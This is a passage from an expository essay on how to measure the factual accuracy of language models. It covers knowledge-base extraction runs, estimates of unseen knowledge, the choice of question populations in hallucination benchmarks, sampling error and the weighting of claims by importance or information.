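Neither the first GPTKB run nor v1.5 ended by itself. To find out whether such a run can end, Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, restricted the procedure to three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German share index DAX 40. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all ten runs on each topic emptied the queue. Other models gave mixed results on Babylon:

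| Model | Runs that ended | Average entities listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 1,670 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 |

The researchers stopped the unfinished runs after 96 hours. Llama 4 Scout had drifted to subjects such as Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947, and Teuken kept adding syllables to a king's name, with each version counted as a new entity. GPT-4.1-mini also failed to finish in Italian, German and French, where it kept producing longer names for the same things, such as "the government of Elam" and then "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period". One such loop is enough to keep a run on all subjects from ever finishing.

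Runs that end still produce different lists. Giordano and Razniewski measure the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of entities in both by the number in at least one. Across repeated English runs on Babylon, it averaged 0.33, even with the model's randomness set to zero. For two lists of equal length, this means half of each list is missing from the other. Groups of three runs had only 564 to 689 entities in common. Some differences are only in wording, since 58% of entities had a very close match in meaning in the other run. But one run gave 14 triples about King Hammurabi and another gave 40, and eight of the ten runs had nothing about the Celestial Bull because they never reached it.

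Starting from a different seed within the topic changed the overlap no more than rerunning the procedure did. Changing the language reduced the overlap to 0.06, even after translation back into English. Giordano and Razniewski did not test different wordings of the English prompt. They recommend keeping only triples that appear in at least three of ten runs, which makes the list more stable but also makes it depend on the chosen threshold.

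Whether a model affirms a relationship can also depend on which of the two entities it is asked about. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages that GPTKB v1.5 records for only one of the spouses and asked GPT-4.1 about the other spouse. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases, no name in 13% and a wrong name in the rest. So even asking every possible question about one spouse would not show what the model affirms about the other.

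### Estimating what is missing

The items on an incomplete list can give some idea of how much is missing. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species they failed to catch. According to *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025), I. J. Good and Alan Turing applied the idea to code-breaking in the Second World War.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator asks a model 100 times to name a physicist and gets 21 different names. Nine names appear once, four appear twice and two appear three times. The other six are common, with 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 and 16 appearances. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next answer is a new name is the number of names seen exactly once divided by the number of answers:

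9/100 = 9%

This is because any of the 100 answers, had it come last, would have been new only if no other answer gave the same name, which is true of nine of them.

This estimates a probability and does not show how many names are missing. The 9% could belong to a single further name or to a million very rare ones. Estimating the number requires a prediction of how many new names would turn up in further answers. Let *t* be the number of further answers divided by the number already collected, and suppose that a name comes up λ times on average in the first batch. If appearances are random and independent, the chance that the name is missing from the first batch but turns up later is

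*e*^(−λ) × (1 − *e*^(−*t*λ))

Expanding the second factor as a series and adding up over all names gives an estimate based only on *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and so on, the numbers of names seen once, twice and three times:

expected new names ≈ *t* *n*₁ − *t*² *n*₂ + *t*³ *n*₃ − …

For another 100 answers, *t* is 1 and the estimate is 9 − 4 + 2 = 7, because the terms for the six common names cancel out. For another 200, *t* is 2, and the name with 16 appearances alone contributes −2¹⁶, or −65,536. The estimate is then −27,630 new names, which is impossible. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimate works well up to *t* = 1 but can become unstable beyond that.

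Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied a more stable version to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities: How Many Theorems Do LLMs Know?* It drops the terms for items seen more than 6, 8 or 10 times and gives less weight to the later terms that remain. Their method, KnowSum, asks a model the same question many times, removes answers that a database doesn't confirm, groups different names for the same thing, counts how often each item appears and then extrapolates. For theorems, they made 30,000 requests for 20 theorems each and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical sources. For diseases, they made 3,000 requests for 50 names each and used a medical catalogue with 11,872 human diseases. These are the results for six of their nine models:

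| Model | Theorems seen | Theorems estimated | Diseases seen | Diseases estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |

The estimates change some rankings. ChatGPT-3.5 produced more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but more of ChatGPT-4o's theorems were rare, so its estimated total is higher. Li and colleagues find this plausible because ChatGPT-4o had more training text.

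KnowSum's estimates imply that Llama 3 3B, a very small model, knows over six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is hard to believe. More likely, Claude repeats the same famous theorems when asked for a list. It might well answer correctly if asked about a less famous theorem by name. KnowSum therefore seems to measure the variety of a model's answers to one kind of request, which is only loosely related to what the model would affirm. Clearer instructions, longer lists per request and more randomness all raised the observed and estimated totals. The theorems in one answer also aren't independent draws, since a model that has just listed a theorem is unlikely to list it again.

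All these totals use *t* = 100, which for theorems means predicting what would turn up in another 60 million answers. Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were close, but the test only went up to *t* = 3.

Li and colleagues also point out that naming a theorem is different from understanding it. Because a name is not a claim, even an accurate count of the theorems a model can name would not show how many true and false claims it would affirm about them.

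### Why the list has no natural end

GPTKB's list depends on its seed, prompt, form of statement and stopping rule. Within one topic, the seed seems to matter least. The prompt matters a good deal. It suggests that a very popular subject may have 50 to 100 facts or more and a less popular one perhaps "5 or 10". The first GPTKB has 860,000 entities with 10 triples and 66,000 with 50. These counts of triples probably reflect the numbers in the prompt more than the amount the model could have written.

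Recording claims as triples (subject, relation, object) about named entities excludes whole kinds of claims. The model is prompted to return an empty list when the subject isn't a named entity, so the knowledge base should have no entries for water or prime numbers. Triples also can't easily express conditions such as "if" or "unless", and they are awkward for facts about three things. For example, GPTKB 2.0 records a city's distance from Dresden with a relation called "distanceToDresden", and it would need another such relation for every other city.

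The stopping rule directly determines the total and can also affect the accuracy. In LLMpedia, for example, the supported share fell with distance from the seed, although in GPTKB v1.5 accuracy stayed roughly level from layer to layer. The 7.3% overlap between the subjects of three models in LLMpedia also depends partly on the stopping rule. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the low figure to real differences in knowledge, but they compared only the first 120,000 articles from each model, and a model may be able to write plenty about a subject it hadn't yet reached.

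Improving these choices would not produce a complete list, because a model also answers questions it has never been asked before. Asked for the sum of 48,213 and 7,906, a good model answers 56,119, even if that sum never appears in its training text. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) calls such a proposition an implicit belief, which a model reconstructs by combining pieces of information, as opposed to an explicit belief, which it absorbed directly from the training text.

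The list of claims a model affirms need not end, even though the model is a file of limited size and researchers can measure in bits how much it stores. A very short program for addition, for example, can produce any number of true sums. There are a trillion ordered pairs of whole numbers below one million, and each gives a sum that a model could affirm. Suppose an evaluator combined these sums with the 100 million triples of GPTKB v1.5, and the model got 99% of the sums right. Its overall accuracy would be about 99% whether three quarters of the triples were true or none were.

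## Scoring by a sample of questions

Evaluators usually score a model on a sample of questions instead of counting the truths it affirms. The evaluator fixes a question population, which is a set of questions together with their frequencies, and draws a sample from it. The model's average score on the sample estimates its average on the whole population. Fixing the frequencies in advance keeps a trillion easy sums from swamping everything else the model affirms. If one in a hundred of the questions people ask is a sum, sums can make up one hundredth of the score, however many the model could do.

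The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed a theory of this kind in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). He wanted to compare social practices, such as rules of evidence in court, by how much true belief they lead to on questions that interest people. On a yes-or-no question, someone certain of the true answer scores 1, someone with no opinion either way scores 0.5, and someone certain of the false answer scores 0. A practice has positive value if it raises people's scores on the questions that interest them.

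Counting an answer only if somebody wants it resolves several of the earlier puzzles. Jones's tape-measure readings don't add to the score unless someone is interested in them, and hardly anyone asks whether the weather is Minnesotan. Questions also provide a unit for scoring. "When was Marie Curie born?" gets one mark, although the right answer implies that she was born before 1868, before 1869 and so on.

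But people's interests differ. Jones outscores Smith for someone who cares only about tape-measure readings, and a model that is excellent on football and poor on medicine scores well for a football fan and badly for a nurse. Averaging over a community helps only after someone has decided who belongs to it and whether a question that a million people ask counts a million times. It's also unclear whether "interest" includes questions that people badly need answered but may never think to ask, such as whether a patient's two medicines are safe together.

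The measure can still be useful despite this objection, but an accuracy figure is incomplete without a description of the population of questions it covers, just as an opinion poll is meaningless without knowing which electorate it covers.

### How the mix of questions sets the score

Let π(*q*) be the share of the population that question *q* makes up, and *c*(*q*) the probability that the model answers it correctly. The model's accuracy on the population is

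*A* = Σ π(*q*) × *c*(*q*)

where Σ means adding up over all questions. This number exists even for infinitely many questions, because the shares add up to 1. An evaluator can also draw questions at random according to these shares, whereas nobody can draw uniformly from an infinite list.

The shares can matter as much as the model does. Suppose, as an invented example, that Model C answers 95% of common questions and 40% of rare ones correctly, while Model D manages 90% and 70%:

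| Common / rare questions | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| 50% / 50% | 67.5% | 80.0% |

Model C's score falls 22 points when the mix of questions changes, although its answers stay the same. It ranks above Model D only if common questions make up more than about 86% of the population.

### Questions chosen because they are hard

Many well-known tests consist of questions chosen because models get them wrong. For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that people often answer falsely, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They discarded those that OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 similar questions without filtering them. The best model of 2021 answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a human. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they had learned more of the misconceptions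 in their training text.

SimpleQA tests obscure facts instead of misconceptions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced its 4,326 short questions, on which GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. The writers kept a question only if at least one of several answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) points out that some of the reference answers were wrong and offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, which models have to answer without search or other tools. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, answered 70.2% of these correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests.

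A test can also start from popular questions and filter them afterwards. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, includes a test called FACTS Parametric, whose questions reflect the interests of many users. Its designers kept only the questions that were still difficult for models. The remaining questions are hard and cover popular subjects, but their frequencies no longer match how often users ask them.

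Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on this part, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. On the part of the benchmark that allows web search, the three models scored 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. The gap between the best and worst scores is 46 points on the first part but only 11 on the second, so someone who will always use a model with search learns little from the first set of scores.

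### Questions that people ask

An evaluator can't measure how often a model is wrong in ordinary use without ordinary questions, and the companies that run chatbots have most of those. The GPT-5 system card, for example, reports OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT traffic.

The news site Aigazine gives later figures from the GPT-5.2 system card, based on prompts designed to mirror ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 Thinking made incorrect claims in 1.1% of cases and a major error in 7.3% of its responses, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the GPT-5 card. The first rate fell by three quarters and the second rose by half for the same model, probably because the prompts, settings or grading differed. Within the later test, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5 Thinking on both rates (0.8% and 5.8%). That comparison is fair, but the figures from the two cards can't be combined to show a trend.

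OpenAI has since reported results on narrower populations. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, the company claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default ChatGPT model at its release, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. A relative reduction doesn't show how many errors remain, because a fall from 2% to 1% and a fall from 40% to 20% are both 50% reductions.

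OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses flagged conversations. It reports whether the model's response contains any error and whether it repeats the error that the user flagged. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates are much higher than in production because the examples are especially likely to produce errors. It also says that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

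That comparison probably favours the newer model, because the conversations come from users of OpenAI's earlier models. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. An evaluator then tests both models on questions the old one got wrong. If the old model repeats its errors, it scores 0% and the new one scores 90%, although they are equally accurate. Real models don't repeat every error, so the true effect would be smaller. OpenAI accepts the same reasoning about its jailbreak tests, where it says older models are expected to score lower because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

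Readers can't always tell from a label such as "hallucination" which population of questions a benchmark samples. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Elsewhere it says that Astra is three times less likely to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is about the ratio between the two scores. The benchmark therefore seems to test claims that a model makes about itself, in which case it doesn't measure accuracy on history or medicine.

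Even with a good sample of traffic, a chatbot's error rate can fall because the questions have changed. People stop asking it questions that it keeps getting wrong. Two companies' error rates also aren't comparable, because their users ask different things. Running several models on the same prompts, as OpenAI did for the GPT-5 card, makes the rates comparable for the models in that test.

### Expert conversations

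Most of these tests use single questions, but *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models over whole conversations in four demanding fields. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. To mix obscure and famous papers, half of those used for the research questions have between 5 and 30 citations and half have more than 1,000.

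A second model reads the conversation and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. In the three fields other than programming, the evaluators use 100 of the opening questions, take up to five claims from each answer, and check whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. A programming answer is scored as a whole and fails if it contains even one invented package or function.

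Even the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of 30.2%. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the source still failed to support the content of 51.6% of claims. Some of those claims may be true, since a correct claim that cites the wrong source also fails.

In the fields with citations, models did worse in later turns and repeated between 3% and 20% of their wrong references from the first turn. However, because the follow-up questions depend on the model's own answers, each model gets slightly different questions after the first turn, and a model that gives more detail may well get harder ones.

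The overall rate is a plain average of the four fields, and a different mix of questions could reverse some rankings. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 failed between 29.0% and 33.0% of the time in every field. GPT-5.2-thinking ranged from 15.8% in programming to 52.6% on research questions, with an average of 38.2%. It would rank above Claude if programming made up more than about 53% of the questions and the other three fields split the rest equally.

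### Civic questions

In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the first results of a test that asks chatbots the same questions every day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions over ten weeks, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID. Its staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

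The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main misinformation on sensitive topics. Many of their errors concerned time. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly said 2025 on some days but said 2022 on others. Asking each chatbot only once would not have revealed this inconsistency.

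Gemini made a subtler error when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and got 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the answer includes the arrivals on 1 August.

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built a much larger civic test in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. They used a model to write nine question-and-answer pairs for each of 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's site, and ended up with 22,066 pairs. Subjects with more pages therefore get more questions, regardless of how many people need or read those pages.

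News reports of civic tests can seem to contradict each other for this reason. In May 2026, the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections, and in nearly 52% of Grok's, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. That sounds much worse than Full Fact's mixed results, but both could be right, because Forum AI asked over 3,100 questions on news topics, failed an answer for a single error and used its own AI model to do the grading.

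### One model on five sets of questions

The failure rates of the 2025 GPT-5 models vary widely between benchmarks, as the table shows. Most of the rates are for gpt-5-thinking, but the LongFact figure covers the whole GPT-5 family, and Hacks/Hackers identifies the model tested on FACTS Parametric only as GPT-5.

| Questions | Web search | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | no | about 1% of claims |
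| ChatGPT traffic | yes | 4.5% of claims |
| SimpleQA | yes | 4.9% of questions |
| FACTS Parametric | no | 44.2% of questions |
| HalluHard | no | 64.8%, averaged over four fields |

Fan and colleagues, who produced the last figure and collected the first and third, attribute the low LongFact rate to its subjects, which are extensively documented on the web. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because the tests also differ in what counts as a failure. For SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, the table counts declining to answer as a failure, and HalluHard requires a source that supports each claim. Still, quoting only the first row or only the last would give a badly misleading idea of the model.

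### How many questions are enough

A sample average has a random error because another sample would have contained different questions. If the evaluator draws *n* questions independently and the model gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and about 95% of such samples give an average within two standard errors of the population's. For 70.2% on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the margin is just under 3 points either way. Halving it would take 4,000 questions. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, which is why a sample works for an infinite population as well as for a large finite one.

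The margin of error is smaller when two models answer the same questions, because they usually both get a question right or both get it wrong. Suppose one model gets 720 of 1,000 questions right and another gets 700. If they answered two separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 points, as large as the lead. If they answered the same 1,000 questions, and only the first was right on 40 of them and only the second on 20, the standard error would be 0.8 points, and the lead would be fairly good evidence that the first model is better.

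These margins don't account for wrong answer keys or bad judges. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items contain errors, so GPT-5-thinking's 95.1% with search is already near the ceiling. A one-point difference between two models at that level may come from one of them matching more of the wrong answers in the key.

An evaluator can often do better than drawing questions completely at random. Stratified sampling divides the population into groups whose shares are known, samples each group separately and weights the results by the shares:

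estimate = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *W*₁ is the first group's share of the population and *p*₁ is the model's accuracy on the questions drawn from that group. The next table applies three designs to Model C, with 1,000 questions from the population in which 90% are common:

| Design | Common | Rare | SE, overall | SE, rare questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | about 900 | about 100 | 0.97 points | 4.9 points |
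| Stratified, in proportion | 900 | 100 | 0.82 points | 4.9 points |
| Stratified, half and half | 500 | 500 | 0.90 points | 2.2 points |

The last design measures rare questions more than twice as precisely and is still more precise overall than the fully random sample. The evaluator must weight the results, because the plain average of those 1,000 answers is 67.5%, while the population's accuracy is 89.5%.

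Importance sampling extends this to individual questions. If the evaluator draws question *q* with probability *g*(*q*) instead of its real share π(*q*), each answer gets a weight that undoes the change:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = π(*q*ᵢ)/*g*(*q*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the half-and-half sample, a common question has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a rare one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With 475 correct answers to common questions and 200 to rare ones, the estimate is (475 × 1.8 + 200 × 0.2)/1,000 = 89.5%, as it should be. With counts of page visits, someone could reweight CitizenQuery in this way, so that popular pages count for more. (Weights for how much a claim matters are a separate choice.)

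The method fails if some questions in the population had no chance of entering the sample. Suppose the designers of a hard test threw out every question that models got right. Weighting the remaining questions cannot make up for the missing ones, so nobody can estimate an everyday error rate from the test's results, even if they know exactly how the designers filtered the questions.

### Claims that come in clusters

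The formula for the standard error assumes independent draws, and the claims in one answer aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get a whole paragraph wrong. If each answer has *m* claims and any two claims in the same answer have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 30 claims per answer and a correlation of only 0.1 between claims in the same answer, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. A test with 100 answers and 3,000 claims is then as informative as one with about 770 independent claims, and its margin of error is nearly twice as wide as the formula for independent claims gives.

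Correlation between claims from the same conversation can make a difference in error rates look more certain than it is. Fan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on legal questions at several levels of reasoning effort, and it hallucinated in 28.8% of about 1,450 claims at low effort and 33.5% of about 1,470 at medium effort. If the claims were independent, that difference would be 2.7 standard errors, which would be solid evidence that more reasoning did harm. But each conversation has up to 15 claims, and if their correlation were 0.1, the design effect would be 2.4 and the difference only 1.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Chance seems a reasonable explanation because the rate at high effort was 25.7%, the lowest of all.

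Repeated questions are an extreme case of clustering. If a chatbot answered each of Full Fact's 22 questions on 70 days, it gave 1,540 answers. If two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,540 answers would give about as much information as 43 independent ones, and at 80% accuracy the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. Even that margin assumes the 22 questions were drawn at random, but fact checkers selected them. The repetition is useful for measuring consistency, but it adds little information about other questions.

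Because errors can cluster, the share of claims that are wrong also doesn't determine the share of answers that contain an error. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (CCStartup, 2025), a press report from the time of GPT-5's release, took the 9.6% of incorrect claims to mean that about one in ten responses could contain hallucinations. But gpt-5-main averaged about 6.5 claims per answer, so the share of answers with at least one error could be anywhere from close to 10%, if the claims in each answer were always all right or all wrong, to about 48%, if errors were independent.

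### When there are no errors at all

If a model gets every one of *n* sampled questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is plainly too optimistic. A better approach is to ask how high the true error rate *e* could be without making a perfect result surprising. The chance of no errors in *n* independent questions is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives an upper bound of approximately

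3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 questions without an error, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For a service that answers a million such questions a day, this still allows nearly 10,000 wrong answers daily. A bound of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 questions without a single error, and more if the questions come in clusters.

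### Sampling from a finite list

These methods work most cleanly on knowledge graphs, which are lists of triples like GPTKB's. The list is finite, so every triple can have the same chance of selection. The claims also exist before the evaluator asks anything, so rewording a question cannot change them. The human check of GPTKB 2.0 sampled 200 triples this way and found 94.5% of them true. The standard error is 1.6 points, and doubling it gives the reported margin of about three points. The margin would be the same if the list had a billion triples instead of 38.4 million.

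Ghosh and colleagues stratified their audit of GPTKB v1.5 by sampling 100 triples from each layer of the list. The later layers are far larger than the first ones, so an overall accuracy figure has to be weighted by layer size. The weighting makes little difference here because accuracy was about the same in every layer.

Clustering triples by entity can reduce the cost of checking them. Once a human has worked out which of several people called John Smith a triple is about, they can check another triple about him quickly. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) exploit this with a two-stage design. They draw entities with probability proportional to their number of triples, check at most a fixed number of triples for each, and average the entities' accuracy rates. An entity with *M*ᵢ of the list's *M* triples has probability *M*ᵢ/*M* of being drawn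 each time, so the expected result is the sum of (*M*ᵢ/*M*) × (the entity's accuracy), which equals the accuracy of the whole list. Their best designs cut the cost of checking by up to 60% for the same precision.

Even sampling triples involves choosing a population. If each triple has the same chance of being sampled, an entity with 50 triples counts ten times as much toward the score as one with 5, whether or not anyone is interested in it.

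### Average case and worst case

Picking questions that models fail makes sense when the aim is to find faults. A developer who wants to correct a model learns more from 100 errors than from 9,900 correct answers. Hard questions also separate strong models that all score close to 100% on ordinary ones, which is one reason Fan and colleagues give for building HalluHard. Where one bad answer could do serious harm, as with a drug dose, a hospital needs to know whether a failure is possible, even if it is too rare to show up in a random sample.

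The resulting rate depends on which questions are selected, however. A hypothetical model that gets 200 of 10,000 everyday questions wrong has an error rate of 2%. If someone builds a test from those 200 questions and another 200 that the model got right, its error rate on the test is 50%. Adding more of the questions it got right could lower the rate to anywhere between 50% and 2%.

*HalluLens* (2025) describes HaluEval 2.0, whose designers compared models' answers and kept the 8,770 questions on which models were most likely to hallucinate. A hallucination rate on those questions can rank models, but it doesn't estimate how often they hallucinate for users. Counts of errors without a total are even harder to interpret. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims, which could be a high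 or a low rate depending on the total number of assessments.

Adversarial designs can also miss important failures. Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models often declined to answer about the invented ones, but they guessed more about the obscure ones. A test with only invented items would have made the models look more reliable than they were.

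Every model gets some questions wrong, so a worst-case score over all possible questions would be zero for every model. But an evaluator can fix a few groups of questions and report the lowest score among them. In HalluHard with search, Claude Opus 4.5 has a hallucination rate of 33.0% in its worst field, and GPT-5.2-thinking has a rate of 52.6% in its worst. Claude ranks higher on this measure whatever share of the questions is about programming. A buyer who doesn't know what staff will ask might reasonably prefer this measure to the average.

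### Leaked questions and changing answers

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training text. The score then partly measures memory of the test. If a model has memorised 20% of the items and would get 60% of the others right, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. A larger sample from the same test wouldn't correct this. A model with web search may also find the answer key online.

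Evaluators can guard against leakage by keeping some questions private, as Majithia and colleagues do with one of their four datasets. If a model does clearly better on the public questions than on private ones from the same population, leakage is a likely cause. Fresh user traffic avoids most of the problem but can't be published, so outsiders have to take the result on trust. Full Fact published its questions with benchmark answers, so readers can check its judgements, but a developer could also correct a model on exactly those 22 questions.

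Answers also go out of date. SimpleQA requires answers that do not change, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* accepts only questions about fixed facts or questions that name a date, such as who was US president in 1995. These rules keep the answer key valid for years, but they exclude questions about who the prime minister is now or how much asylum seekers receive. Many of the errors Full Fact found were on such questions. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a weekly asylum payment of £8.86, which TRT Haber says had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A model could do very well on stable facts and still give people outdated information about their rights.

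A test that includes facts that change needs somebody to update its answer key. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that changes in government policy will make parts of their dataset outdated. If nobody updates it, a model that gives the current rules will score lower than one that gives the old rules.

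## Weighting claims by importance, content and closeness to the truth

A sample of questions can match what people ask and still treat every answer as equally valuable. Someone who looks up a medicine may want to know both the maximum dose and the colour of the tablets, and a plain average gives each answer one mark. An evaluator can instead give each claim a weight *w*ᵢ and calculate

weighted precision = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

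where *x*ᵢ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose, as an invented example, that an answer makes ten claims about the medicine and only the maximum dose is wrong. Its precision is 90% with equal weights, but 50% if the dose has a weight of 9 and every other claim a weight of 1.

The weights could reflect how important a claim is or how much information it contains. An evaluator could also give a false claim partial credit for being close to the truth, instead of a 0.

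### Trivial truths

Many philosophers have described inquiry as a search for a large amount of truth. William Alston, whom Treanor quotes, held that people want "as much truth as possible" while avoiding false beliefs. Ernest Sosa objected with the case of someone in a dentist's waiting room who finds all the magazines taken. If truth is what matters, this person should read the telephone book, which is full of truths they don't know. A cubic foot of the Sahara contains even more, since every grain of sand lies at an exact distance and direction from every other grain.

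Treanor sets out the objection as a short argument:

1. If inquiry aims at truth, it aims equally at every truth.
2. Inquiry does not aim equally at every truth.
3. Therefore inquiry does not aim at truth.

Philosophers who accept this argument have looked for another goal, such as understanding or satisfying curiosity. An evaluator who agreed would probably measure usefulness instead of accuracy. Treanor rejects the first premise because some truths may contain more truth than others, as in his comparison with gold mining. If he is right, some weights are correct regardless of what anyone cares about, whereas the objectors' view implies that weights only reflect what somebody wants to know.

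Importance also differs from practical usefulness. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, imagines a man who writes a Wikipedia article on the history of his front lawn, covering the height of the grass over the years and the mowers he has used. The claims are true and verified, but Wikipedia rejects the article. Yet it publishes articles on alchemy and quasars, which hardly ever help a reader make a decision. Conversely, the result of a coin flip is very useful to someone who has bet on it but of no wider interest. The evaluator of a medical chatbot and the editor of an encyclopedia would therefore choose different weights. Levinstein leaves open whether importance is the same for everyone or varies from person to person.

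Nobody has a method for finding objective weights, so someone has to choose them, such as the people who write a rubric or a language model that rates each fact. The choice can easily decide which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model gets the dose right but the colour and shape of the tablets wrong. With equal weights it scores 80%, against the first model's 90%, but it ranks higher if the dose counts more than twice as much as any other claim. An evaluator can at least publish the weights and report whether the ranking holds under other reasonable ones.

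Weighting also doesn't solve the problem of units. If the splitter divides the description of the tablets into five claims instead of two and each has a weight of 1, the dose makes up a smaller share of the total weight. One remedy is to give each topic a fixed weight and divide it among the claims the splitter finds on that topic.

### Weighting by information

In the early 1950s, the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed measuring the content of a statement by how much it rules out. If *p* is the statement's probability before anyone checks it, their two measures are

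content = 1 − *p*

information = −log₂ *p*

The unit of the second measure is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Take the weather example again, and assume that the eight combinations of hot or not, rainy or not and windy or not are equally probable:

| Statement | *p* | Content | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot or not hot | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
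| hot or rainy | 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.42 bits |
| hot | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| hot and rainy | 1/4 | 0.75 | 2 bits |
| hot, rainy and windy | 1/8 | 0.875 | 3 bits |
| hot and not hot | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Measuring claims by their information solves the splitting problem without any atomic facts. The information in "*A* and *B*" is always the information in *A* plus the information in *B* for someone who already knows *A*. So "Francis is a bachelor" contains as many bits as "adult", "male" and "unmarried" together, and a claim that repeats an earlier one adds no information. Miller's redescription of the weather doesn't change the amount of information either, because "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" picks out one of the same eight combinations and also contains 3 bits.

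The drawback is that every weight now depends on a prior probability, and different people have different priors. The claim "Marie Curie was born in 1867" contains 6.6 bits of information for someone who thinks 100 birth years are equally likely, but 5.3 bits for someone who has already narrowed them down to 40. An evaluator could use a language model's probabilities, as CORE does for its weights, but then the score depends on that model.

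Even with an agreed prior, the amount of information in a claim is a poor guide to its importance. A ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits if all such numbers are equally likely, five times as much as Curie's birth year. Weighting claims by information would therefore make Sosa's telephone book one of the most valuable texts a model could reproduce. It would also give correct sums no weight. Like "hot or not hot", a correct sum could not have been false, so its probability is 1 and it contains no information.

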